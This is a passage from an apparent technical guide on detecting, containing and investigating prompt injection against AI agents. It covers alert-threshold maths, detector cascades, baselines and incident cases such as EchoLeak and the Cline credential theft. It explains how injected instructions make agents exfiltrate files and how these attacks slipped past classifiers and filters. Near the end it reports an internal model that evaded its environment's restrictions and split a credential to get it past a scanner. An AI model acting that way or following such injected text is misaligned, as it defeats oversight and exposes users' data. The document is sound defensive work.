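A slanted summary is even harder to detect. Suppose the user asks for a comparison of three suppliers' quotes, and one quote contains hidden text telling the model to play down that supplier's delivery problems. The agent opens the three files it was asked to open and writes a misleading answer, so rules on tool calls, MELON and IPIGuard would find nothing unusual. Task Shield has a chance because it also examines instructions in tool results and the agent's written replies, but its model would have to recognise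 that favouring one supplier isn't part of comparing them. An operator could have a second model check the summary against the original quotes, though this would add cost and the hidden text could mislead that model too. For this kind of attack, scanning the documents before the agent reads them is more promising than monitoring its actions.

### A legitimate change of plan

Detectors can also mistake useful work for an attack. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a genuine invoice, and the payment instructions on it require a purchase order number from an earlier email. The assistant searches the mailbox for the number. The user never mentioned this search, and text from an outsider prompted it, as with the search for tax documents at step 4.

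IPIGuard would restrict the search unless the agent had planned for it. MELON might raise a false alarm, since a masked run that reads the invoice could also search for the number. AgentArmor would trace the decision to search back to an untrusted email. Task Shield suits this case well, because a model can recognise that finding the number helps to pay the invoice. The same flexibility lets an attacker invent a plausible reason for the agent to look at the tax documents.

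Sometimes the user explicitly tells an assistant to follow the instructions in a document. Jia, Qin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to complete everything on a to-do list. The list includes paying the electricity bill and buying groceries, and these become the user's goals even though the user never typed them. Wang and colleagues found that most of AgentArmor's failures came from cases like this. In one, the user told the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely, and an attacker had added an instruction to the notice.

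AgentArmor has a setting that controls whether agents may follow instructions in documents when the user asks them to. Forbidding this helped AgentArmor catch more attacks, but agents completed fewer tasks and there were more false alarms. In one group of attacks that relied on agents having this permission, AgentArmor caught only 40% of those that would otherwise have succeeded.

No analysis of the trace can fully settle these cases, because the user may not have known what the document would say. An operator can let the agent follow a document's instructions when the actions are easy to undo, such as searching or drafting, and require the user's approval before the agent sends, pays or deletes anything. Ordinary software should write the approval request from the tool call, and include the recipient or amount and the document that prompted the action. With the landlord's notice, the user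 could then see that an unexpected payment request came from the notice, and decide whether the landlord had really asked for it.

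## Setting alert thresholds when attacks are rare

People can check only a limited number of alerts, so an operator has to decide how high a detector's score must be before software raises one. Approving a payment takes a user a few seconds, while reading a whole session might take an analyst five minutes. Published tests are a poor guide to setting this threshold, because they contain far more attacks than live traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces. In the tests that mixed attacks with harmless cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total.

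### Why most alerts are false

Let *p* be the share of sessions that contain an attack, *T* the detector's true positive rate and *F* its false positive rate. Out of *N* sessions, *pN* contain an attack, and the detector flags *pTN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* sessions are harmless, and it flags (1 − *p*)*FN* of those. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and *N* cancels out:

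precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

In this invented example, an email assistant handles a million sessions a day, and 10 of them contain a poisoned message. A detector with *T* = 95% and *F* = 1% flags an average of 9.5 poisoned sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones a day, so its precision is about 0.1%. At five minutes per alert, analysts would need more than 800 hours to review one day's alerts.

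The base-rate fallacy is judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector flagged every intrusive record, it had to flag as few as 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. Flagging only 70% of the intrusive records lowered that share to 58%, whereas flagging 1 in 1,000 harmless records lowered it to about 2%.

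The email assistant needs a similarly low false positive rate:

| False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

Half the alerts are real when *pT* = (1 − *p*)*F*, which here means an *F* of about 1 in 105,000. In practice, results would be worse than the table shows, because raising the threshold to lower *F* also lowers *T*. Even if half the alerts are real, that may not be enough. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

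The value of *p* is uncertain too. Counts of injections on the web give only a rough idea of it, since they don't measure how many agents read the injected pages.

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, falls sharply when attacks are rare. One of the simple classifiers that Abbasi and colleagues tested had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions contained attacks and 0.4% if 0.1% did. *StepShield* (2026) reports a language model judge with a true positive rate (*T*) of 95.4% and a false positive rate (*F*) of 5.6%, and calculates that 60% of its alerts would be real if 8.1% of sessions went wrong. With 10 attacks in a million sessions, only about one alert in 5,900 would be real.

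Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions a detector monitors. At a 2% attack rate, the simple classifier's precision was 11.7% against ordinary sessions and 3.9% against harmless sessions that resembled attacks. A bank's assistant and a security company's assistant could therefore get very different precision from the same detector at the same threshold.

### Measuring a very low false positive rate

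Most tests are too small to show that a detector's false positive rate is as low as 1 in 100,000. *PVDetector* (2026), for example, sets its threshold to give at most 1% false positives on 100 harmless queries. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, a classifier based on word counts flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. Its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, which would mean 4,000 false alerts a day for the email assistant. As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms in *n* harmless cases, its false positive rate is probably below 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

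An operator with a million sessions a day can collect enough to estimate the false-positive rate, *F*, in an afternoon by running the detector on live traffic without acting on its output, a practice called shadow deployment. If *F* is 0.1% or more, the operator doesn't need to label the sessions, because nearly all the alerts are false and the overall alert rate is a good estimate of *F*. If *F* is near 1 in 100,000, about half the alerts could be real, so analysts have to read them and count only the false ones. This is manageable at about 20 alerts a day. Neither method shows how many attacks the detector missed.

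The operator should count flagged sessions rather than flagged tool results, because false alarms on single results add up over a session, as they did over whole tasks in Liu's test.

### Adding a second detector

Suppose the operator runs a second detector, with *T* = 90% and *F* = 1%, only on the sessions that the first one flagged. If the two detectors make their errors independently, the second keeps 90% of the 9.5 true alerts and 1% of the 10,000 false ones.

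| | First detector alone | Both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| False alerts a day | 10,000 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 8% |
| Attacks caught | 95% | 85.5% |

Analysts could read 109 alerts in about nine hours. Adding a third detector like the second seems like a solution because it would leave 7.7 true alerts and one false one.

Errors are rarely independent, though. A harmless email that triggers a false alert from one detector often contains something that would trigger another, such as a quoted attack in a warning from the security team. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 false alerts come from emails like this, and the second detector flags 500 of them and 90 of the other 9,000. Analysts then get 590 false alerts instead of 100, and precision falls from 8% to 1.4%. Detectors that share training data or start from the same language model are especially likely to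 make the same mistakes.

The same overlap helps a little with real attacks. The attacks that the first detector catches tend to be easier to detect, so the second may catch more than 90% of them. But an attacker has to fool only one of the two detectors, because a session raises an alert only if both flag it.

Detectors that use different evidence should overlap less in what they flag. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of jailbreak detector at Anthropic, a probe that reads the protected model's activations and a separate language model trained as a classifier. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and averaging them stopped more attacks than either detector did alone. The correlations come from attempted jailbreaks, so they don't show whether the two detectors would also raise different false alarms.

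### The cost and delay of a cascade

A cascade runs a cheap detector on every case and an expensive one only on the cases the first flags. If the detectors cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per case, and the first flags a share *e* of cases, the average cost per case is *c*₁ + *ec*₂. The first detector's threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage only adds the cost of a second check.

In an early version of the Anthropic system, the first classifier used about a third as much computation as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The system therefore used about 43% of the computation needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for most of that. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with a probe, which needs almost no extra computation because it uses activations the protected model has already computed. The final system passed on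 5.5% of traffic and used about 40 times less computation than one large classifier checking everything. During a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries. That rate is very low for a production system, but it would still produce 500 alerts a day in the invoice assistant's traffic.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds, which Google DeepMind tested on requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade allows requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. The language model handled fewer than 10% of cases, and the cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. For prompt injection, this design could block blatant attacks without waiting for the language model.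 The upper threshold would have to be very high, because false alarms above it would be blocked without a second check.

Average delay follows the same formula. If a small classifier takes 19 milliseconds, as the smaller Prompt Guard 2 did in Meta's tests, and sends 1% of texts to a judge that takes a second, the average delay is 29 milliseconds, although each flagged text waits an extra second. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that, in a cascade that filters toxic text, widening the band of scores that counted as uncertain sent most texts to the last stage and raised the delay from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds. On four other datasets, the wider band barely changed accuracy, so an operator should check that extra escalations improve detection.

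Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a cascade that checks the actions of Claude Code, a coding agent. Auto mode replaces most of the agent's requests for approval with a classifier. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the same model reasons about the action before making a final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, this second step cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%.

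It also let more dangerous actions through. The share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic examples of data theft, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases where the agent exceeded its instructions. The two stages use the same model and almost the same prompt, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and the improvement presumably comes from the reasoning.

### Different thresholds for reading a page and sending money

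The right threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *q* be the probability that a flagged action is part of an attack, *M* the cost of letting an attack through and *C* the cost of interrupting a harmless action. Interrupting is worthwhile when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, or

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

Suppose a confirmation request counts as 1 unit of harm to the user and a stolen payment counts as 2,000. Software should then ask for confirmation whenever *q* is above 0.05%. An alert with a precision of 0.1% is good enough to justify asking, though it would be useless to an analyst. Now suppose that dropping a harmless web page counts as 5 units because the user loses information, and letting the agent read a poisoned one counts as 45 because later checks will usually prevent any damage. Software should drop the page only if *q* is above 10%. The threshold for sending money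 should therefore be much lower than for reading a page. The operator has to estimate these harms and check on real cases what probability a given score stands for.

Checking only consequential actions also improves precision, because attacks are more common among them. Suppose 20,000 of the million sessions send something to a new address, including 8 of the 10 poisoned ones. The first detector, applied only to those sessions, would raise 7.6 true alerts and 200 false ones. The higher attack rate alone would increase its precision from 0.1% to 3.7%. However, it would miss the other two attacks, which might have altered a summary or deleted a file.

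Auto mode sorts actions in a similar way. File reads and searches skip the action classifier, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go through it. A separate probe scans tool outputs. If it detects a possible injection, it only adds a warning for the agent, because nothing has been sent or deleted at that point.

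Operators can also make false alarms less disruptive. If every alarm ended the session, a false positive rate of 0.4% would stop about 55% of harmless sessions with 200 checked actions, assuming independent errors. Auto mode instead returns the refusal and the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the session if nobody is available.

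Sending every payment with a *q* above 0.05% to the user may work worse than the formula suggests, since *C* grows as people get tired of being asked. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's manual approval requests and that many stopped reading them closely. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default on most plans, and claimed that auto mode had caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's own tests.

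Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies based on waiting time, starting from the same dilemma: acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. An operator can wait after an agent has read a suspicious page, but not when the agent is about to make a payment.

### Baselines across many sessions

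An attacker who sends the same poisoned invoice to 500 companies leaves weak evidence in many sessions. Software can combine it by counting events across all sessions each hour and comparing the counts with a baseline. Four measures are especially useful:

- **Failed calls.** The rate may rise while an attacker is refining an attack. An outage at the mail provider has the same effect, so the software should count refusals and technical errors separately.
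- **Mix of tools.** If sending normally makes up 5% of an assistant's calls and rises to 8%, something has changed, though it may only be the end of the tax year.
- **New destinations.** An assistant often writes to an address that its user has never contacted. It is much stranger if the assistants of 30 unrelated users write to the same new address within an hour.
- **Repeated text.** Software can compute a short code from each suspicious passage and count how many sessions contain the same one. Newsletters also reach thousands of people, so the count means more if the same sessions then made unusual calls. Attackers can vary the wording, which calls for a comparison that tolerates small differences.

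The choice of measure matters more than the statistics, because narrow counts can reveal small attacks, while totals reveal only large campaigns or faults. Suppose the million daily sessions make 5 million tool calls, of which 2%, or 100,000, fail. Random variation alone would move that total by about 300 from day to day, so nobody would notice if the 10 poisoned sessions added 20 failed calls. Now suppose the software counts only refused attempts to send files to a new address after the assistant has read a stranger's email. If there are normally three of these a day, ten more would stand out at once.

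If a detection system updates its own baseline, an attacker can gradually train it to treat attacks as normal, a weakness Axelsson noted in early intrusion detectors. An operator can reduce this risk by having someone review each change to the baseline before it takes effect.

### Detecting a small but lasting shift

A simple alarm goes off when one hour's count is far above normal. It misses an attack that raises the count slightly for many hours. The cumulative-sum test, which factories have long used to monitor production quality, adds up the small excesses:

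*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ* − μ − *k*)

Here *xₜ* is the count in hour *t* and μ is its normal average. The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from accumulating. Operators commonly set it to half the shift they want to detect. The sum starts at 0 and never falls below it, so a quiet night doesn't hide a later rise. An alarm goes off when *Sₜ* exceeds a limit *h*.

For example, suppose policies normally refuse 20 calls an hour, and the operator wants to detect a rise of about 6. It sets μ = 20, *k* = 3 and *h* = 20, so each hour adds *xₜ* − 23 to the sum:

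| Hour | Refused calls (*xₜ*) | *xₜ* − 23 | *Sₜ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 28 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 27 | 4 | 14 |
| 7 | 30 | 7 | 21 |

The alarm goes off in hour 7. If the refusals are unrelated to one another, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so a simple alarm set three standard deviations above average would need 34 refusals in one hour and would not have gone off at any point.

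Raising *h* reduces false alarms but delays detection. The operator can choose *h* by running the test on several months of past counts and seeing how often it would have gone off. Office hours and weekends change the counts, so μ should be the average for each hour of the week. The test takes hours to respond, so it can't protect the first victims, but it can show that an attack is spreading before any single session looks alarming. An attacker who keeps the increase below *k* will still avoid detection.

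### When an update moves the baseline

The operator's own changes can set off the same alarm. A new model version may retry failed calls more often or search twice before answering. If the operator revises the system prompt so that the assistant confirms details by email, the assistant will send more messages. A new tool changes the mix of calls and may contact addresses that no earlier session used.

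Updates can also cause more false positives in detectors trained on older traces. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of tools in their test sessions to imitate the arrival of new ones. With every name hidden, the false positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% for the simple classifier and from 4.5% to 73.7% for a small model that reads the sequence of calls. Hiding a random fifth of the names during training kept the sequence model's rate between about 5% and 7%. An operator who expects to add tools should train its detectors with some names hidden in the same way.

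Detectors make more errors on new kinds of work, even when the names are familiar. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet, the detector that labels each step of a session, from its published description. It flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions in the fields it had trained on, but between 4.6% and 10.6% in three new fields. In two other new fields, the share of attacks it caught fell to 34.5% and 62.0%. Resetting a threshold to restore the old number of alerts doesn't restore the detector's accuracy. When the researchers did this for the sequence model, using 200 unlabelled sessions from each new field, the model caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

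To distinguish the effects of an update from those of an attack, the operator can release the update to a small share of users first and keep a separate baseline for each version. A poisoned newsletter will usually reach users of both versions, whereas a change in behaviour caused by the update will appear only in the new one. This comparison fails if the attack works only on the new version.

Fixed test tasks help show whether a rise in failed calls comes from a model update or from live traffic. The operator prepares a few hundred ordinary requests and a test mailbox that never changes and contains no attacks, then runs the old and new models on them. Any difference must come from the update or from chance, because no attacker can reach the mailbox. Suppose that failed calls in live traffic rise from 2% to 3.6% after a new model arrives. If the old model fails on 80 of 4,000 test calls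 and the new one on 140, a rise from 2% to 3.5%, the update explains nearly all of the change. If both fail on about 80, the cause is probably in the live traffic, and someone should look for an attack, an outage or a change in what users are asking for.

A model can behave differently on the same input, so the operator should run each task several times. If an outside company hosts the model and might change it without notice, the operator should repeat the whole set every day. The tasks also need to resemble current use, since testing with invoice requests, for example, won't show how a new model handles calendars.

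## Containing and investigating a suspected injection

When an alert goes off, nobody knows yet whether the attack is real. In the invoice example, the assistant sends the tax documents six seconds after it searches for them, so the first response has to be automatic. The operator therefore needs to decide in advance which response each alert triggers. The list below gives the main responses, from mildest to strongest.

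| Response | What it prevents | Cost to a user wrongly flagged | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspect text | The model acting on the instruction | Missing information | Before the model acts on the text |
| Ask the user to confirm | One harmful action, if the user spots it | A few seconds and some patience | Before the action |
| Block one action | That action, though perhaps not another route to the same result | A task left unfinished | Before the action |
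| Pause the session | Everything the agent would do next | A wait for someone to review it | Best before the action, still useful after it |
| Revoke credentials | Further use of the account by the agent or a thief | Signing in again; other programs may stop working | Can follow the action |
| Clean stored memory | The instruction returning in a later session | Lost notes and preferences | Can follow, but before the next session |
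| Switch off a feature for everyone | The same attack on other users | All users lose the feature | Can follow the first cases |

### Removing the text

If an invoice hides an instruction in tiny white text, software can remove that text and pass on the rest, so a false alarm barely affects the user. If the software can't separate the instruction from the rest of the message, it has to drop the whole message and tell the user, who might otherwise leave a genuine invoice unpaid.

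Removing a suspicious message can still work after the model has read it. If the application resends the conversation with each model call, software can delete the message and everything the model wrote after reading it, then let the assistant continue from there. Deleting the message alone isn't enough, because the model may already have copied the attacker's goal into its plan. Deletion doesn't undo tool calls that have already run.

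### Asking the user to confirm

The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) recommends human approval before an AI tool runs code or makes a high-impact change, such as erasing data, but approval protects users only if they read the request.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people who keep getting harmless requests stop reading them.

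Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no projects to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But real users also approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users who choose auto mode may differ from those who approve manually, so the experiment is better evidence than this comparison.

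The wording of a request matters too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that may send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. An injected note leads it to put the raw invoice rows in the attachment. The agent then asks to send the file, and the request looks harmless because the user has approved the auditor and the file name is ordinary. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and showed each group of 20 a different kind of prompt:

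| Information in the prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

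Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain, since the estimated reduction is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People may also do worse in practice, because a user who sees one attack in thousands of requests has much less reason to be suspicious than these volunteers had.

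Sending people fewer approval requests doesn't by itself ensure that they block unwanted actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent that sometimes did things they hadn't asked for. One group set standing rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting something. This group received an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action, but the share of unwanted behaviour it blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The groups differed in several ways, so the study can't show why the group with rules did worse.

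Some users avoid approval requests by turning on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 of them, and in 31, the approval prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

For the invoice assistant, a useful prompt would state that the assistant is about to send three tax documents to an address the user has never written to, and that the user asked only for a summary. Even a good prompt will fail fairly often, so the operator shouldn't rely on it alone to prevent irreversible actions.

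### Blocking an action or pausing the session

Blocking an action leaves the injected instruction in the model's input, and agents often look for another way after a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests and then watched the agent try a different approach. They couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. In a case at Anthropic that involved no attacker, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

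If software blocks the message at step 5, the email assistant might put the tax documents in a shared folder or attach them to a calendar invitation. The block should therefore stop private files from leaving the company, whichever tool the assistant uses. Claude Code has a similar category, sending code or secrets outside, that its auto mode classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

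A second attempt to send the documents out is a good reason to pause the session. Software also has to cancel pending calls, because a message already queued would still be sent. Pausing preserves the session's state, so the user can continue after a false alarm and an investigator can examine the session after a real attack. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for a summary of invoices, but it could make an agent miss a payment deadline.

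### Revoking credentials, cleaning memory and switching off features

Revoking the email assistant's access key to the mailbox cuts off the assistant and anyone who has copied the key, but it can't recover the tax documents. If an injection made a coding agent read a file of passwords, changing those passwords is more urgent than revoking the agent's own key. Each agent should have a separate key, so that revoking one doesn't stop unrelated programs. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel's advice includes short-lived credentials, which expire even if nobody notices a theft.

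Stored memory needs separate treatment because an instruction there survives the end of the session. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes a mild case, in which buttons on some company websites open the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Software can delete every entry that the suspect session wrote, then check later sessions that read those entries, since the model may have copied the claim into new entries. If nobody recorded which session wrote each entry, the operator has to restore an older copy of the memory or wipe it, and the user loses recent notes either way.

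Switching off a feature for everyone makes sense when many users face the same attack and no narrower measure stops it. Separate switches for each feature limit the disruption. For example, the operator could stop all its assistants from sending attachments to new addresses but still let them summarise mail. Whoever is on duty at night needs the authority to use the switches, because the assistants could send out more documents while that person waits for a manager.

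### Investigating the sixth invoice

Suppose the alert comes one second after the assistant has sent the tax documents. Software pauses the session and revokes the assistant's key, and an analyst takes over.

The analyst should copy the trace, the original message with its headers and attachments, and the assistant's memory before cleaning up. Deleting the email from the mailbox removes the attack text, and wiping the memory removes any sign that the attacker wrote to it. The copies need the same access limits as the trace store.

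Next, investigators establish the extent of the incident. In June, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for investigating its Copilot and Azure AI services. Investigators start with who used the system, when, and which services were involved. They then look at what the system accessed before interpreting the detectors' alerts. For agents, they also check what data each was authorised to use and whether it used that access as expected. In the invoice example, they would find one user, one session of about a minute, six opened messages and three stolen files. Other cases are less clear because some AI activity is hard to attribute to a named user, as TechInformed notes in its coverage of the playbook.

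To find the source text, the analyst searches the trace for the first appearance of the outside address, which is in the sixth message. The analyst can test whether that message caused the forwarding by replaying the session in an isolated copy of the mailbox, with a send tool that only records what it would have sent. If the assistant forwards the documents in 14 of 20 replays with the sixth message and in none of 20 without it, the message is almost certainly the cause. One or two replays wouldn't be enough, because a model may behave differently each time and the copy may be imperfect, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes about its own replays.

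An injected instruction can come from outside the content the user opened. Microsoft (2026) described a hypothetical finance analyst who asks an AI tool to summarise a news article, using a link in which an attacker has put an instruction after the # sign. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the website, so an investigator would find nothing wrong with the article or in the site's logs. The instruction would appear only in the full link and in the text the tool gave to the model.

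The analyst also has to look for changes that outlast the session, such as a new mail-forwarding rule, a newly shared folder or a new entry in the assistant's memory. If the analyst misses one, the theft could continue after the assistant is back in service.

The operator then searches for other sessions in which the assistant read content from the same source. Searching for the sender, the outside address and the hidden text will find exact copies. To find reworded versions, staff can look for sessions in which the assistant read text that people cannot see and then sent files to a new address. The search should go back several weeks, in case the attacker ran earlier tests, and include sessions that raised no alert.

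Suppose 400 mailboxes received the message, 55 assistants opened it, and 3 of those sent documents to the attacker. The operator can remove the message from the other 345 mailboxes before an assistant reads it. Staff should fully investigate the 3 thefts and check the remaining 52 sessions for less obvious effects, such as a false account number in a summary.

The users whose documents were stolen should hear first, because the assistant's summary gave them no sign of the theft. They need to know which files were taken, when, and how to guard against someone using their tax details to impersonate them. If the assistant serves a business, the business's security and legal staff also need to know quickly, because data protection law may set a deadline for reporting the theft. The warning should identify the email by sender, subject and time but leave out the hidden text, because some recipients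 will ask an assistant to summarise the warning, and the assistant could follow the hidden instructions.

### Who noticed, and after how long

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, a group of outside security researchers, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. An attacker only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material. Instructions in the email told it to put the most sensitive information it had into the web address of an image. The employee's software then loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

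The attack got past several defences. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because it read like an ordinary request to its human recipient. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in a less common format. The browser blocked images from unknown sites but allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch the attacker's address. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

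Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, about four months after the discovery, and published an advisory on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips such links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot in some contexts. In a statement to Dark Reading (*Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'*, 2025), Microsoft thanked Aim Labs for reporting the flaw before it affected customers. Because there was no known attack, the case shows how long the repair took but not how long detection would take.

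Two related flaws also took weeks or months to repair. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), researchers found an earlier Copilot flaw involving a malicious email in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI learned of in June 2025 and fixed in early August. ShadowLeak could make the agent send data from a user's inbox directly from OpenAI's servers, so a company might find no trace of the theft in its own browser or device records.

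A 2026 attack on Cline, a coding agent, reached real users. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. In December 2025, Cline set up a model to sort incoming bug reports and let it run commands. Anyone could inject instructions by filing a report. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, told Cline about the flaw on 1 January, but the company didn't act until he published it on 9 February. It then removed the sorting system within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. Staff deleted the wrong key for npm, a service that distributes software packages, and left the exposed one active. The management page they used to check showed no active keys.

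On 17 February, someone used that key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source project, on users' machines. About eight hours later, Cline replaced the release and revoked the key. Rizwan doesn't state what alerted the company. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker had found Khan's public test of the flaw and used the injection to steal credentials. The theft must have happened before Cline removed the sorting system on 9 February, so the attacker had a working key for at least eight days.

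Cline audited every release since December and compared the npm packages with the source code file by file. It stopped using long-lived npm keys, and its staff must now test that old credentials no longer work. OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no stolen user data, but the attacker could have used the same access to distribute much more harmful software.

None of these is a clear case of monitoring catching an injection against real users as it happened. The closest is the discovery of the "Summarize with AI" buttons. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 memory-planting prompts from 31 companies over 60 days. This shows that defenders can find attempts in the wild, but not how many assistants stored the claims or how soon anyone noticed. Companies have little reason to publicise attacks they stop, so the lack of a public example is weak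 evidence that monitoring fails.

Monitoring has also led a company to suspend a system when no attacker was involved. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The model had been told to post its results only on Slack, but it got around the restrictions on its test environment and posted them publicly on GitHub, following the instructions for its benchmark. In another case, it split an access credential in two to get it past a scanner. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step could look acceptable by itself. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures with the new safeguards, then restored limited access under continued monitoring.

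## How new attacks are discovered and reported

Outside researchers discovered EchoLeak and the flaw in Cline's bug-report system, so an operator that relies only on its own alerts will learn of many attacks late. Operators also need threat intelligence, which is evidence about what attackers do, collected in a form defenders can act on.

### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
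|---|---|---|
| Web scan | Injections on public pages and how common they are | Email, private documents and pages behind logins; whether any agent obeyed |
| Security vendor's customer data | Attacks that reached real companies, including files on their machines | Attacks on everyone else |
| Decoy system | Attacks sent by email or other private routes to anyone who looks like a target | Attacks on carefully chosen victims; attackers who recognise the decoy |
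| Bug bounty | Working attacks on a particular product, with steps to reproduce them | Whether criminals use the same method |
| Red-team contest | How often attacks succeed against known models | Which attacks criminals choose |
| Incident report | Real harm and how it happened | Attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed |

A web scan could not find the sixth invoice because it arrived by email. A security vendor might find it if one of the recipients used the vendor's mail filter. A decoy might also catch it. The operator could create a mailbox for an invented accounts clerk, put fake tax documents in it, publish the address on a website and connect an email assistant whose send tool only records messages. If the assistant tried to forward the documents, the record would show what the attacker wanted and where the files would have gone. But an attacker who researches victims before writing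 to them would probably not email the invented clerk.

Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who report flaws privately. They produce detailed reports, since researchers usually have to demonstrate an attack to get paid. Contests give better estimates of how often attacks succeed because the organisers can count every attempt, as Dziemian and colleagues did. Incident reports are the best evidence of harm, but they depend on victims who notice an attack and are willing to describe it publicly.

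Public web pages are much easier to collect than private email, so most figures for how common injections are come from the web.

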